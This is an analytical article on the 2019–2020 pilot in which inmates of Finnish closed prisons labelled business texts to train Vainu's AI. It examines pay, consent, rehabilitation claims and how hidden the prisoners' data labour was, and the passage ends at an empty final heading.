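# Prisoners Training AI in Finland: Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein's Study of Data Labour

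## How prisoners came to label text for Vainu

In 2019 and 2020, inmates of two Finnish prisons used laptops to read texts about companies and mark what the texts contained. Their answers trained the artificial intelligence (AI) of Vainu, a Helsinki software company that sells information about businesses to sales teams. Vainu and Finland's state prison agency set up the work as a pilot for a new kind of prison employment. The agency was then called the Criminal Sanctions Agency (RISE, after its Finnish acronym) and is now the Prison and Probation Service. Both sites were closed prisons, which are more secure than Finland's open prisons, where inmates live and work under looser conditions.

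Newspapers and technology sites in several countries reported the launch. The fullest scholarly account is "Prisoners training AI: Ghosts, humans and values in data labour", by Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein, a chapter in *Everyday Automation* (Pink, Berg and colleagues, 2022), an open-access book about automated technology in daily life. Lehtiniemi, who holds a doctorate in economic sociology, was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki's Centre for Consumer Society Research. Ruckenstein, one of the book's four editors, was an associate professor at the same centre. She is now a professor and leads a research group on algorithms in society.

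The two researchers interviewed Vainu representatives and prison service officials, and read documents about the project. They also had permits to observe the work and hold interviews inside the prisons, but Covid-19 closed the prisons to visitors, and the pilot ended before the researchers could go in. The published chapter therefore contains no interviews with prisoners. Its information about their experience comes from prison staff and the company, both of which had put effort into the project and wanted it to succeed.

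Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein described their evidence differently in an earlier abstract for a conference panel, *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy* (Kaun, Velkova and colleagues, 2020). The abstract lists interviews with "prison workers" and observations of prisoners labelling text. The later, more detailed chapter lists neither. Researchers usually submit such abstracts months ahead, so this one may describe fieldwork that the two still expected to do. Researchers also planned to talk with prisoners in a second AI project, which the prison service began with a construction data company called Metroc. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* that the Helsinki researchers would observe the work and speak with the inmates doing it.

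### Data labelling and ghost work

Software like Vainu's learns from examples. Suppose a developer wants a program to recognise news of company takeovers. Journalists can describe a takeover in too many ways for the developer to write a rule for each, so the developer gathers a large number of articles and asks people to label each one as reporting a takeover or not. These labelled articles are the training data. A statistical model adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels, and the developer can then run it on unlabelled articles.

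Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein use the term data labour for the human work that makes data usable, including labelling, cleaning and editing it. This comes before the better-known work of data scientists, who need usable data for their analyses. Satu Rahkila, a senior specialist at the prison service, described the pilot at a conference in Cyprus in May 2019. In *Prisoners Involved in the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahkila (2019) says that compiling training data is often the hardest phase in developing an AI application.

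Companies commonly buy data labour on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. A company posts a task and a price, then pays people who meet its criteria for each task they complete. In late 2020, one of Vainu's tasks there was to label the organisations, persons, locations and job titles in a business news article. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein explain that when Vainu's model encounters something it does not recognise, the system automatically orders more training data from workers on Mechanical Turk or a similar platform. On a visit to Vainu's office, they saw a large wall screen with running statistics on these workers.

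In a 2019 book, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for paid human work that keeps automated services running and goes largely unnoticed. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein treat the prison pilot as an unusual case of ghost work, because people in closed prisons are out of public sight even before they start labelling.

### Why Vainu needed readers of Finnish

Vainu, named after the Finnish word for "hunch", helps companies that sell to other companies decide whom to approach and when. It gathers public material such as financial statements, business news, company websites and social media posts, and turns it into a structured database. Vainu collects roughly half a million texts a day, according to its launch announcement, which the trade site SalesTech Star reprinted as *Prison Inmates to Develop NLP for B2B Sales*. Rahkila put the number of Finnish texts about companies in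 the thousands per day. The software must identify which companies each text concerns and what has happened to them.

Names cause much of the difficulty. "Nokia" in a Finnish text may mean a municipality, a company or a mobile phone. *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor*, an article for the technology site The Verge (Chen, 2019), gives "apple" as an English example. Someone has to tell the model whether a story is about the technology company or a fruit business with "apple" in its name. A person who knows the language and the country can tell which is meant at a glance.

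Vainu opened a Mechanical Turk account to have English text labelled, but this did not work for Finnish. Tuomas Rasila, a co-founder of Vainu and its chief technology officer, told Chen that the platform was "not really that useful" for the language. Lilly Irani, a communication scholar at the University of California at San Diego whom Chen interviewed, pointed out that most Mechanical Turk workers are in the United States, while AI systems need training specific to a culture. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein add that Finland's social benefits make very low-paid piecework unattractive, so few people who read Finnish seek work on such platforms. More than five million people read Finnish, but Vainu could not find enough of them willing to label text on call at Mechanical Turk's rates.

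The company tried or considered several ways round this. Machine-translating the Finnish texts into English, so that English-speaking workers could label them, produced too many errors. Interns had labelled Finnish text for Vainu, but Rasila told Chen that the company had only one trainee on the job and could see that this would not be enough. Vainu also considered staffing agencies, and in other countries whose languages have few speakers it had hired freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork.

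Agency staff or freelancers would have cost more than Mechanical Turk, but Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein report that availability was a bigger obstacle than price. When a machine learning system runs into trouble, it needs labels from many people promptly, and temporary staff leave once they finish a batch. Vainu did not expect this need to shrink as its models improved, because models that could handle one problem would then be applied to others, which require new training data. The company therefore wanted a pool of Finnish readers who would be available every week.

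Vainu's founders thought of using prisoners partly because the company's offices happened to be in the same building as the headquarters of the prison service. Rasila told Chen that their thought was, "Hey, we could actually use prison labor." Vainu and the prison service signed an annual contract based on the number of tasks. Vainu paid the prison service, which handled the inmates' allowance and chose who took part.

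### The work, step by step

Rahkila's slides give the most detailed description of the procedure. Vainu first selected a text, such as a news item or a page from a company's website. An inmate logged in on a laptop with an individual code from the prison staff, and Vainu's application showed the text and a task. When the inmate finished, the company received the completed task but not the inmate's identity.

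In some tasks, the inmate answered a question about the whole text, such as whether the article was about the acquisition of a company. In others, the inmate found the named entities, the words or phrases that name something specific, and coloured them by type. Companies and other organisations were green, locations yellow, people's names red and job titles violet.

Inmates had instructions to consider the context when choosing a colour, and Rahkila's example shows why. In the sentence "the city of Helsinki hires 1000 summer workers", a hurried reader might colour the city yellow, as a location. The right colour is green, for an organisation, because the city is acting as an employer. If the sentence were about a firm opening an office in the city of Helsinki, the same words would refer to a location and should be yellow.

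No list of names can teach a program this distinction, because Helsinki would need two colours at once. The model has to learn it from the surrounding words, which it can do only if people have correctly labelled many sentences of both kinds. The distinction also mattered commercially to Vainu. An organisation about to hire a thousand people is a potential customer for many suppliers, and a database that filed the sentence under geography would miss it.

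According to the prison service's announcement, quoted by Newcomb (2019) in the Fortune article *Finland Is Using Inmates to Help a Start-Up Train Its Artificial Intelligence*, the same question went to several people to produce high-quality material. This reasoning is common in data labelling. One reader may misunderstand a sentence or click the wrong button, but several readers working separately will seldom make the same mistake. If their answers agree, the label is probably right, and if they differ, the text may be ambiguous.

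This safeguard depends on people answering independently, which the prison setting did not guarantee. A counsellor who supervised women in the pilot told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that they sat in silence at computers in a shared room but at times asked one another how to solve a problem. If two women who conferred had the same text, their agreement would have been weaker evidence that the label was correct. Vainu was still content with the results. The company could check the quality of the answers automatically, and its representatives told the researchers that the inmates' work was better than what they had learned to expect from Mechanical Turk. The chapter gives no error rates to support the company's assessment.

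Vainu added the finished labels to the training data for its Finnish model. A better model made the database more accurate, which helped Vainu's Finnish clients target their sales.

### The laptops

Inmates of closed prisons in Finland have extremely restricted access to computers and networks, and a laptop on a ward arouses suspicion. One counsellor told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that people assume a prisoner who gets hold of a computer will "go to the dark web to buy drugs". The prison service therefore made a written security agreement with Vainu and checked the computers before using them.

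Each laptop ran in kiosk mode, which limits a computer to one application. Rahkila compared it to a ticket machine at a railway station. The laptop connected to the internet through its own SIM card, which nobody could remove or change without breaking a seal. The mobile operator had built restrictions into the card, so even an inmate who got out of the application could reach only approved addresses, such as those beginning with the address of Vainu's task page.

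Other measures were meant to stop people from physically carrying data in or out. The laptops' hard drives kept nothing after shutdown, and their USB ports and other external connections did not work. Each laptop also had a tag with a unique identification code, which Vainu recorded with the serial number so that it could trace a faulty or stolen machine.

Inmates worked in dedicated spaces while prison officers watched. They used laptops with mobile connections, so the work required neither a workshop nor a prison network and could in principle be done anywhere in the building. The people running the pilot talked about moving it into the cells later.

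### Scale and dates

The pilot lasted 15 months, according to Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein. It took place in three wards across two closed prisons, one in Helsinki and one in Turku. The first ward was a women's ward in an otherwise male prison. By May 2019, according to Rahkila, work had also just begun in a male ward of the other prison. The two prisons then had ten workstations between them. Inmates worked part-time and could share a workstation, one in the morning and another in the afternoon.

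Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that a few dozen prisoners took part, while Rasila estimated to Chen in March 2019 that a little less than 100 did, each working a few hours a day. The lower figure is much easier to believe. Ten laptops, each used by one prisoner in the morning and another in the afternoon, occupy twenty people a day, and when Rasila gave his estimate the second prison had barely started, if it had started at all. Nearly a hundred inmates could perhaps have taken turns over several weeks, but the researchers count only a few dozen for the whole pilot, including the months of growth after Rasila spoke.

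Accounts of the starting date also differ. Rahkila gives March 2019, the month in which Vainu and the prison service announced the project. Chen, writing on 28 March, reported that the partnership had begun about three months earlier, around the turn of the year. That spring, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence wrote in *Finland offers AI training to inmates* that the collaboration had begun "earlier this year", which would fit either date. Chen's date most likely refers to the agreement between the company and the agency, and Rahkila's to the official launch. Fifteen months from March 2019 is June 2020, and new managers at Vainu decided to stop that summer.

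## Rehabilitation or exploitation: pay, choice and skills

Chen's article on the launch was headed "Empowerment or exploitation?", and later commentators have argued in much the same terms. The prison service and Vainu presented the labelling as rehabilitation, while critics saw a company using cheap labour from inmates who could read Finnish. The two sides often argued about different things: what the inmates earned, how free they were to refuse, and whether the work taught them anything useful. The pilot could do well on one of these and badly on another.

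### Pay

Vainu's payments to the prison service rose with the number of completed tasks, but the inmates' daily allowance did not.

Vainu told Chen that it paid about as much per task as it would have on Mechanical Turk. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein report that the prison service priced the tasks like any other prison work, by estimating how many an inmate would complete in a given time. They do not give the price, but the news-labelling task that Vainu listed on Mechanical Turk in late 2020 paid $0.36 per article. This was extremely low by Finnish standards, though not among the lowest prices on the platform. They also cite a 2018 study by Hara and colleagues, which found median earnings of about $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk.

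The inmates received €4.62 a day for labelling data. This was an activity allowance, the small sum Finnish prisoners get for taking part in work, courses or programmes. Closed prisons pay the allowance at two levels, and inmates who did labelling got the higher one. They did not have to work a full day or meet a quota, and they typically worked no more than a few hours.

Their hourly pay therefore depended on how long they spent at the laptop. Min reports in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers* that a session in the later Metroc project typically lasted three hours. At €4.62 for three hours, they earned €1.54 an hour, the rate Taylor (2023) reported for Metroc in *Long hours and low wages*. Someone who labelled for only two hours would have earned €2.31 an hour.

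How much the state kept is unknown. Neither Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein nor Chen gives the contract price, the number of tasks or the total that Vainu paid. A rough calculation shows how much the state's share depends on these figures. At the exchange rates of the time, €4.62 was a little over $5, about what Vainu would have paid on Mechanical Turk for fifteen news articles. An inmate who earned the prison service $2 an hour, the Mechanical Turk median, would have brought in $6 in three hours, leaving less than a dollar towards supervision. If the inmate had worked twice as fast, the state would have kept more than half the money.

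Pia Puolakka, a project manager at the prison service, defended the pay in the Metroc project to Min. She said that labellers receive the same as inmates in other prison jobs, and that prisoners do not have to pay for housing or food. The basic allowance is the same, but the *Imprisonment Act* (2005) also lets prisons pay an output-based commission for assembly, packaging and comparable work. No account of the labelling mentions such a commission.

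A prisoner can get by on €4.62 because the prison covers living costs, but this does not show how much the work was worth to the company. Finnish law does not always treat free board as a reason for low pay, either. Under the Act, inmates of open prisons who work for an outside employer receive wages instead of the allowance. If a prisoner has permission to take a job outside the prison, the pay and terms must be close to normal for that job.

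Ben Taylor, a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, objected that without prison labour Metroc would probably struggle to find Finns for such work. He called the use of low-paid labellers a cost-cutting strategy. That description fits Vainu only partly. Inmates received €1.54 an hour, but this was not the rate Vainu paid, and the company's main difficulty was finding Finnish readers. Low pay was part of that difficulty, because people outside prison, unlike prisoners, had better options.

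### Choice

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that prisons expect inmates of closed wards to take part in "freely chosen" activities. The Imprisonment Act goes further and requires prisoners to take part in some activity that the prison organises or approves, unless their health, functional capacity or age prevents it. EuroPris' *Information on the enforcement of sentences in Finland* (2018) lists the same requirement, so the duty already applied when the pilot began.

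The duty is not specific to labelling. An inmate who disliked reading business news could ask for a course or another job, and no account of the pilot suggests that staff ordered anyone to label text. But under the Act, an official decides where to place each prisoner, taking into account their sentence plan and the prison's security. Breaching the Act is a disciplinary infraction, punishable by anything from a warning to ten days in solitary confinement, so a prisoner who refused every activity could, at least in principle, be punished. As a milder incentive, regular participants can get two weekdays off a month.

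Inmates had to do some activity, so choosing labelling shows only that an inmate preferred it to the others on offer. The same inmate might not have done it for €4.62 if doing nothing had been allowed. One inmate in the Metroc project, whom Min calls Robin, cited a wish for meaningful activity, curiosity about AI, and money, but preferred physical work. The prison service passed on Min's questions and translated the answers, so Robin may have been less candid than in a private interview.

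International law is stricter about prison work when a private company benefits. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its Forced Labour Convention in 1930, and Finland has ratified it. The convention defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. It exempts the work of convicted prisoners only if a public authority supervises and controls the work and does not hire the prisoners out to a private person or organisation, or otherwise put them "at the disposal of" one.

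The pilot met the condition about supervision because the prison service chose the inmates and its officers watched them work. It is debatable whether it met the condition about private companies. In the pilot's favour, Vainu bought completed tasks and had no say over who did them, but the inmates worked on Vainu's laptops, in its application, on texts it had selected.

According to Jarman and Heard's *Labouring behind bars* (2023), the ILO's committee of experts applies the condition even to prison workshops that make goods for private buyers. It accepts such work only if prisoners give free and informed consent and the conditions are close to those of free employment. Prisoners should be able to withdraw without being penalised or losing privileges. Their pay may be below market wages, but not so far below that it could be called exploitative. The committee does not accept new skills as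 a substitute for any of these requirements.

By this standard, the pilot does worst on pay, because €1.54 an hour is far below a Finnish wage. Consent is harder to judge, because inmates could apparently refuse labelling but had to do some activity. The pilot does better on safety, because the Imprisonment Act extends occupational safety law to prisoners.

However, the committee's guidance is not binding. Jarman and Heard note that some governments reject it as an obstacle to companies that would offer prisoners useful work. The European Convention on Human Rights is more permissive, as it exempts work done "in the ordinary course of detention". The pilot fell short of what the ILO's experts recommend, but it was not clearly unlawful.

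### The case for rehabilitation

The prison service defended the work more as rehabilitation than as a job. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2019), it said it was developing prison work with a focus on rehabilitation and on "skills needed in future working life".

This follows from Finnish penal policy. Under the Imprisonment Act, a prison sentence consists only of the loss or restriction of liberty, and the aim is to make prisoners readier to live without crime. Under what Finns call the normality principle, also in the Act, prison conditions should match those outside as far as possible. Finland imprisons few people. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein report 2,748 inmates in 2019, or 50 per 100,000 inhabitants, about half the European median and 7% of the US rate. They also warn against idealising Finnish prisons, which they describe as "harsh and hopeless places" despite the policy.

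Officials told the researchers that many inmates of closed wards struggle with learning and think poorly of themselves as learners. Labelling made them read, interpret and solve small problems. One counsellor contrasted this with jobs such as putting screws in boxes, where you can "check your brain at the door". The counsellor who supervised the women was struck by their concentration, which staff could not take for granted.

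Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein heard more than once about a woman from an ethnic minority who had never used a computer. After some encouragement she tried the work, enjoyed news stories she would not otherwise have read, and grew more comfortable with the computer. She also liked being able to say she had helped create AI, which sounded better than folding socks or packing screws. The story shows what officials hoped for, and it may well be true, but it concerns one person and comes from people who wanted the project to continue.

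The prison service deliberately began with inmates who had few other opportunities. Metalwork and woodwork need workshops and take place in groups, which rules out some prisoners. Labelling needed only a laptop, which is harder to use as a weapon than a hammer. Officials started with the women's ward and also thought the work suitable for young inmates in adult prisons and for prisoners in isolation. Many of those in isolation, such as sex offenders, had asked to be kept apart.

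The pilot brought work to people whom the workshops left out, which is one of the better arguments for it. But having few alternatives also weakens the claim that these prisoners chose the work freely. For someone in isolation, work done alone in a cell offers an occupation but no practice in working with other people.

### Doubts about the skills

Vainu's co-founder, Rasila, provided some of the strongest evidence against the promise that the work would teach job skills. He told Chen that the experience would be useful in the future because global demand for training AI was growing. But he also said that the tasks had "zero learning curve" and required only the ability to read. Experience with such tasks would do little to impress an employer.

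Sarah T. Roberts, an information science professor at UCLA, called this kind of work "rote, menial, and repetitive". She told Chen that a university researcher who tried to use prisoners in the same way would not pass an ethics review. Lilly Irani saw the work as an old form of labour exploitation that the companies, by talking about AI, had presented as prison reform. Irani was drawing on the long dispute over prison labour in the United States, where penal policy is very different, and both professors were reacting to a project that had barely started. But their point about the tasks applies in any country, because colouring company names green is repetitive wherever it is done.

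The officials wanted inmates to read, concentrate and get used to a computer, a more modest aim than a career in data labour. For a nervous beginner, a task that takes no time to learn may be a good start. Satu Rahkila of the prison service later told Min that some inmates with bad memories of school or work are afraid at first, then find that the labelling is not complicated. This is plausible, but it is a much smaller claim than saying the work prepares people for future working life.

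Sama, a company that labels data in Kenya and Uganda, has made similar promises to poor jobseekers. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues interviewed 46 workers and managers at its centres. They cite a randomised trial in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average over three years than those who did not. Yet several workers said annotation skills were useful only at other annotation firms. Many valued what they had learned about communication, office work and computers, but better jobs were scarce. The researchers also found low pay and contracts as short as a week. Sama raised wages and lengthened its contracts after the researchers presented their results.

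The comparison has limits, because Sama's workers were free and had families to support on their wages. The gain in earnings also came from a programme that included a job, which the Finnish pilot did not offer on release. The workers' view that the general skills were worth more than the labelling itself is still relevant to the Finnish pilot. Sama's staff could learn these skills through courses and office life, while Vainu's labellers had only a laptop locked to a single application.

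Interviews from a Finnish women's prison suggest that such a laptop might do little to help prisoners return to society. For *Digital Inclusion in Finnish Smart Prison*, Järveläinen and Rantanen (2026) interviewed 12 women between 2021 and 2023. The women did not label data, but each had a laptop in her cell for messages to staff, electronic forms, video calls and a small selection of websites. In 15 interviews, the researchers asked whether they agreed that digitalisation significantly eases re-entry into society and desistance from crime. The women agreed in two interviews, disagreed in seven and had reservations in six.

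Some women valued the chance to learn, and one of them, aged 27, thought that handling matters electronically in prison would make it easier to apply for support, school or work outside. The women complained mainly about restrictions. Staff held the women's electronic IDs, so the women could not log in to public services or apply for housing by themselves. The same researchers conclude in a companion article based on 37 interviews with staff and prisoners, *Incarcerated People's Limitations of Digital Agency and Re-entry into Digitalised Society* (2026), that online access can support re-entry but that the women lacked skills, access and independence. Vainu's labellers could do far less with their machines than these women could. They might have become less afraid of computers, but they could not practise the online errands they would face on release.

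Nobody has published figures on whether Vainu's labellers found work or reoffended after release. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that the short experiment gave no clear answer on the merits of prison data labour. With only a few dozen participants, even a careful follow-up would have had trouble detecting an effect. Järveläinen and Rantanen give a recidivism rate of 45% for women in Finnish prisons. At that rate, 13 or 14 out of 30 labellers would reoffend. If the work cut the rate to 35%, three fewer would reoffend, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

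### The warning about traumatic content

The texts that inmates read for Vainu were harmless, but workers in Kenya who helped to train ChatGPT had to read psychologically harmful material. When Wired magazine reported on the Metroc project, a researcher from Human Rights Watch warned that Finland was setting a precedent. The researcher said that companies might see prisoners as an untapped source of labour and send them traumatic content to label.

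In a blog post, *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi replied that one could equally ask what stops companies from making prisoners handle toxic materials with their bare hands. The answer in both cases is that there are rules. Finnish prisons are strictly regulated, technology companies cannot reshape them as they like, and prison rules would not allow such content. Lehtiniemi added that outsiders should still monitor any AI work in prisons closely.

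This is a reasonable reply for Finland. The prison service decides which work to accept, and it considered the inmates' safety and the AI's purpose before agreeing to Vainu's tasks. In their chapter, Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein call it "unthinkable" that prisoners would have to sift through violent or pornographic material. The Imprisonment Act supports them in general terms by requiring the authorities to respect prisoners' dignity and limit the harm of imprisonment.

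But the Act leaves the detailed rules on prison work to the prison service, which also sells that work to companies. Protection from disturbing texts therefore depends a good deal on officials making the same judgement they made in 2019. The reply also covers only Finland, but a precedent set there can influence prison systems with weaker rules. Vainu told Chen it hoped to expand to other countries where few people would do this work in the local language.

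## Hidden work: who can see the person doing the labelling

Lehtiniemi recommended that outsiders monitor AI work in prisons, which they can do only if they can find out who does it and under what conditions. This is difficult with data labour anywhere. The "ghosts" in the title of Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's chapter allude to Gray and Suri's term "ghost work", the little-noticed paid labour behind automated services. The researchers thought the prisoners, the "humans" in the title, were less hidden than workers on an ordinary online platform.

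### How AI services hide their workers

Customers of a service like Vainu's receive information about companies but no record of the people whose labels taught the software to find it. Lilly Irani, who later criticised the pilot, called such workers "the hidden faces of automation" in a 2016 article of that name. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein use the phrase for the data labour that keeps automated services running. Labellers do standardised, machine-like work that machines cannot yet do unaided, so people can easily credit the software with what the labellers contribute.

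Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein cite a 2021 article by Gemma Newlands, who argues that AI providers deliberately obscure the human effort that goes into creating and training their services. The motive is probably commercial, since a product sold as automatic looks less impressive if it depends on people doing piecework.

Platforms such as Mechanical Turk also hide workers by showing them only as ID numbers. A company that posts a task sets criteria for who may do it, but it does not pick individuals and cannot identify them by name or location. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein note that academic research on human work with data also usually overlooks the people who clean and label the data, focusing instead on experts such as data scientists. In their 2020 conference abstract, they warn that imagining AI without people makes it harder to understand how such systems affect human lives, work and organisations.

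### From ghosts to people

Prison labelling can seem like the most hidden kind of data labour, because inmates of closed prisons are out of sight whatever work they do. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein called it "an extreme example of ghost work" in their abstract, because people with little access to technology were helping to build AI in a place with hardly any computers. They kept part of this view in their later chapter, where they wrote that the ghost-like qualities of data labour are accentuated when prisoners do it.

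Vainu's system could link each task to a pseudonymous ID, a code that stands for a person without naming them, but the company did not know or control who logged in with which code. Vainu stressed publicly that it wanted only the finished labels and was neither aware of nor interested in how the prison organised the work.

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein point out that Mechanical Turk connects its customers' software to human workers and matches those workers with tasks. In the pilot, Vainu built the connection, but prison staff did the matching. Officials and counsellors considered which inmates the work might suit and what it might do for them after release. The researchers write that this created "new kinds of caring relations" and conclude that inmates "are not ghosts but real people".

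Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein are right that the prison work differs from Mechanical Turk, where nobody asks whether a task will help a nervous reader gain confidence. But the difference is more about care than visibility. Mechanical Turk workers also have families and neighbours who know them. They count as ghosts because the companies and customers who benefit from their work do not notice them, and prison counsellors neither buy nor use Vainu's database. The counsellors would also have known the inmates if the inmates had been packing screws.

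The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that prison labelling, unlike Mechanical Turk, placed an institution with a legal duty towards the workers between them and Vainu. This could make the work safer and more useful to inmates without making them any more visible to the company.

### Visible to whom?

The prisoners were, if anything, more anonymous to Vainu than workers on Mechanical Turk, where the company could set the criteria for taking part. The anonymity was justified, because Vainu would have learned from a list of names who was in prison. But it also made the work less useful as job experience. Vainu could not confirm to an employer that a particular person had helped to train its AI, because it never learned who its labellers were. The prison service could have confirmed this, but only by revealing that the applicant had been in prison.

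Vainu was open about using prisoners. It announced the project, and its co-founder gave interviews about it, so Newlands's account of companies that obscure human labour does not quite fit. A phrase in her subtitle, "strategic visibility", is more accurate, because Vainu publicised the prisoners as a group, which made a good story for a small software company, while each labeller was known only by a code.

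Prison staff saw the labellers every day. A counsellor might notice that somebody was struggling with a task, but an officer was there partly because a laptop in a closed prison is a security risk. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein describe prisons as places of very unequal power and extreme surveillance. An inmate with a complaint about the work would probably have had to take it first to the people who supervised it, and might have thought it wiser to keep quiet.

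Researchers saw much less of the labellers. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein insist on the prisoners' humanity in their chapter, but they describe them entirely through other people because they never met the labellers during the pilot. Two Swedish media scholars, Stiernstedt and Kaun (2021), also rely on other people's accounts in *The Prison Media Complex*. They report that around ten women were labelling business publications at one Finnish prison in the autumn of 2019, based on Chen's article and an interview with Vainu's co-founder, Tuomas Rasila.

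The public knew that the project existed, but heard about it mainly from the people who ran it. Journalists had a similar problem with the later Metroc project. Min quoted an inmate, Robin, whose answers came only through Pia Puolakka, the prison service official who also defended the pay in the article. The prison service asked Min not to reveal Robin's gender, and readers cannot tell how officials chose Robin.

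Even so, the prison service evidently let some unflattering material through. Robin said the project had provided some understanding of AI and "some rhythm in my everyday life", but described the work as a way to pass the time and get money. Robin also wrote that the pay had started at €3 a day and later rose to €4.62. None of the officials Min quotes mentions the lower rate.

Oğuz Alyanak, a cultural anthropologist at the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork project, gave Min a more general warning that the public may not easily learn about problems at work in a strictly regulated setting. He could not comment on the Finnish case specifically, so his warning is a reason for caution rather than evidence of hidden abuse. In the same article, Lehtiniemi again stressed that regulation protects prisoners from technology companies.

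The rules that prevent a company from changing conditions in a prison also prevent a journalist from walking in to check them. Lehtiniemi's argument gives a good reason to expect fewer abuses by companies. It is less reassuring if the prison itself is the problem, for example if staff pressure inmates to take part, because the prison also controls who may speak to them.

### The case for extreme invisibility

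Anne Kaun and Fredrik Stiernstedt of Södertörn University in Sweden, with Alexis Logsdon of the University of Minnesota Libraries, took a darker view on the same 2020 conference panel. They observe that prisoners are locked up, while platform workers can log out. People on Mechanical Turk and Upwork already work separately, which makes political organisation difficult. The three researchers argue that digital labour in prisons takes "this alienation and invisibility to its extreme".

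They based this on research in Sweden and the United States rather than on a study of Vainu. American prisoners, for example, digitise newspapers, school yearbooks and genealogical records for state archives. People who consult these records online seldom think about who scanned them, or that it may have been a prisoner.

In their later article, Stiernstedt and Kaun describe how inmates at Kumla prison in Sweden make the newspaper stands found in most of the country's grocery shops and kiosks. Shoppers regularly see the stands without knowing who made them. The researchers also had trouble tracing such work, because the Swedish prison service's customer register for 2018 listed at least 37 media companies but not what each had ordered. They learned about the products by interviewing production managers at two prisons. Labels would be even harder to trace, because they aren't visible in the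 trained model and leave no object in a shop.

The three researchers also count being tracked as digital labour, since it produces valuable data. Stiernstedt and Kaun report that inmates of many US prisons may use the telephone only if they agree to have their calls recorded and used to train voice recognition software. Vainu's labellers at least had a defined task, knew its purpose and received an allowance for it.

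Alienation, in the sense of isolation from other workers, describes the Finnish pilot poorly. The women who labelled for Vainu shared a room and could ask one another for help, and Metroc's labellers sit in groups of three, so they have more company than many people on Mechanical Turk. The description would fit labelling in cells, which officials had considered, much better. But although the labellers could help one another with difficult sentences, no account of the pilot mentions any means of bargaining over pay or conditions.

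Kaun, Logsdon and Stiernstedt are more persuasive when they argue that the labellers are invisible, at least to the company and the public. Vainu knew less about its prison labellers than it could have known about almost any other workforce. Journalists and researchers needed the prison's consent to meet the prisoners, whereas they can contact platform workers without an employer's permission.

### Data workers outside prison

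Workers outside prison are also hard to see, often because a large technology company hires another firm to employ them. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, say that data workers are often invisible and criticise the opaque business practices around them. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, has collected several examples. In one, from 2025, the news site Equal Times found workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through the company Scale AI. The workers reported earning less than the legal minimum wage and having no health insurance or paid leave.

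Unlike Vainu's labellers, many of these workers have been able to describe their jobs to researchers directly. In June 2025, an international alliance of content moderators, who remove violent and disturbing posts from online platforms, published a report based on surveys and in-depth interviews with moderators in six countries. According to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025), the alliance called on companies including TikTok, Meta and OpenAI to protect moderators' mental health throughout their supply chains. The alliance is campaigning for better conditions, so its report should be read with some care, as should the Finnish officials' praise for their own project.

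Vainu's labellers read business news, so we can learn little about them from the moderators' psychological injuries. The moderators' report is relevant because the workers themselves could say what was wrong. Sama's workers, for example, contradicted some of the company's promises when Muldoon, Cant and colleagues interviewed them, and the company later improved their terms. Interviews with Vainu's labellers might have confirmed or undermined the officials' optimism.

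Free workers can also draw attention to themselves, though at some risk. According to SOMO, staff in Dublin went on strike in January 2026 at Covalen, a contractor whose services for Meta include AI training. According to media reports from September 2025, workers improving Google's Gemini models at the contractor GlobalLogic lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. The news site Intercept Brasil found that a platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

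Prisoners had less to fear from losing a labelling job than many free data workers. An August 2026 article in The Conversation, summarised in Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* (2026), describes data work as often low-paid, repetitive and precarious. The work in Finnish prisons was also low-paid and repetitive, but inmates did not depend on it for food or housing, and could receive an allowance for another activity if it ended. However, they had fewer ways than many free data workers to make a complaint public.

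### What Finland's Social Democrats proposed

Finnish politicians have recently taken up the rights of data workers, though not those of prisoners in particular. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a resolution on data annotators, AI trainers and content moderators at their congress in late May 2026. IceNews' *Finland’s Social Democrats push to protect AI’s invisible workers* (2026) reported in June that the party had approved "new legislation", but the resolution was party policy, not law. It may matter more after the next parliamentary election, since Helsinki Times reported in *Finland's Social Democrats re-elect Antti Lindtman as leader* (2026) that the party was leading the polls.

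The resolution concerns the largely outsourced workforce in the Global South behind systems used in Finnish workplaces, such as ChatGPT and Copilot. It calls these workers the "coal miners of the 21st century". IceNews lists its complaints as extremely low wages, psychologically harmful material, few opportunities to organise, and technology companies' failure to recognise the workers as employees. IceNews reports no specific measures to address these problems and no mention of prison labour.

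Apart from those about harmful material, these complaints could also apply to Vainu's labellers, who received an allowance rather than a wage, had no apparent means of bargaining and were not Vainu's employees. Finland has far more power over their conditions than over those of a contractor's staff in Kenya. Its parliament can amend the Imprisonment Act, and its prison service could publish its contract prices or make it easier for journalists to interview inmates in private.

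In *Digijättien on kannettava vastuu työntekijöiden oikeuksista koko alihankintaketjussa* (autumn 2026), the board of SAK, a Finnish trade union confederation, called on technology companies to take responsibility for workers' rights throughout the subcontracting chain. If the same principle applied to prison work, a company in Vainu's position could still leave the prison service to keep track of the inmates' names, but it would have to take an interest in their pay and conditions.

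## What the company and the prison wanted, and why the project ended

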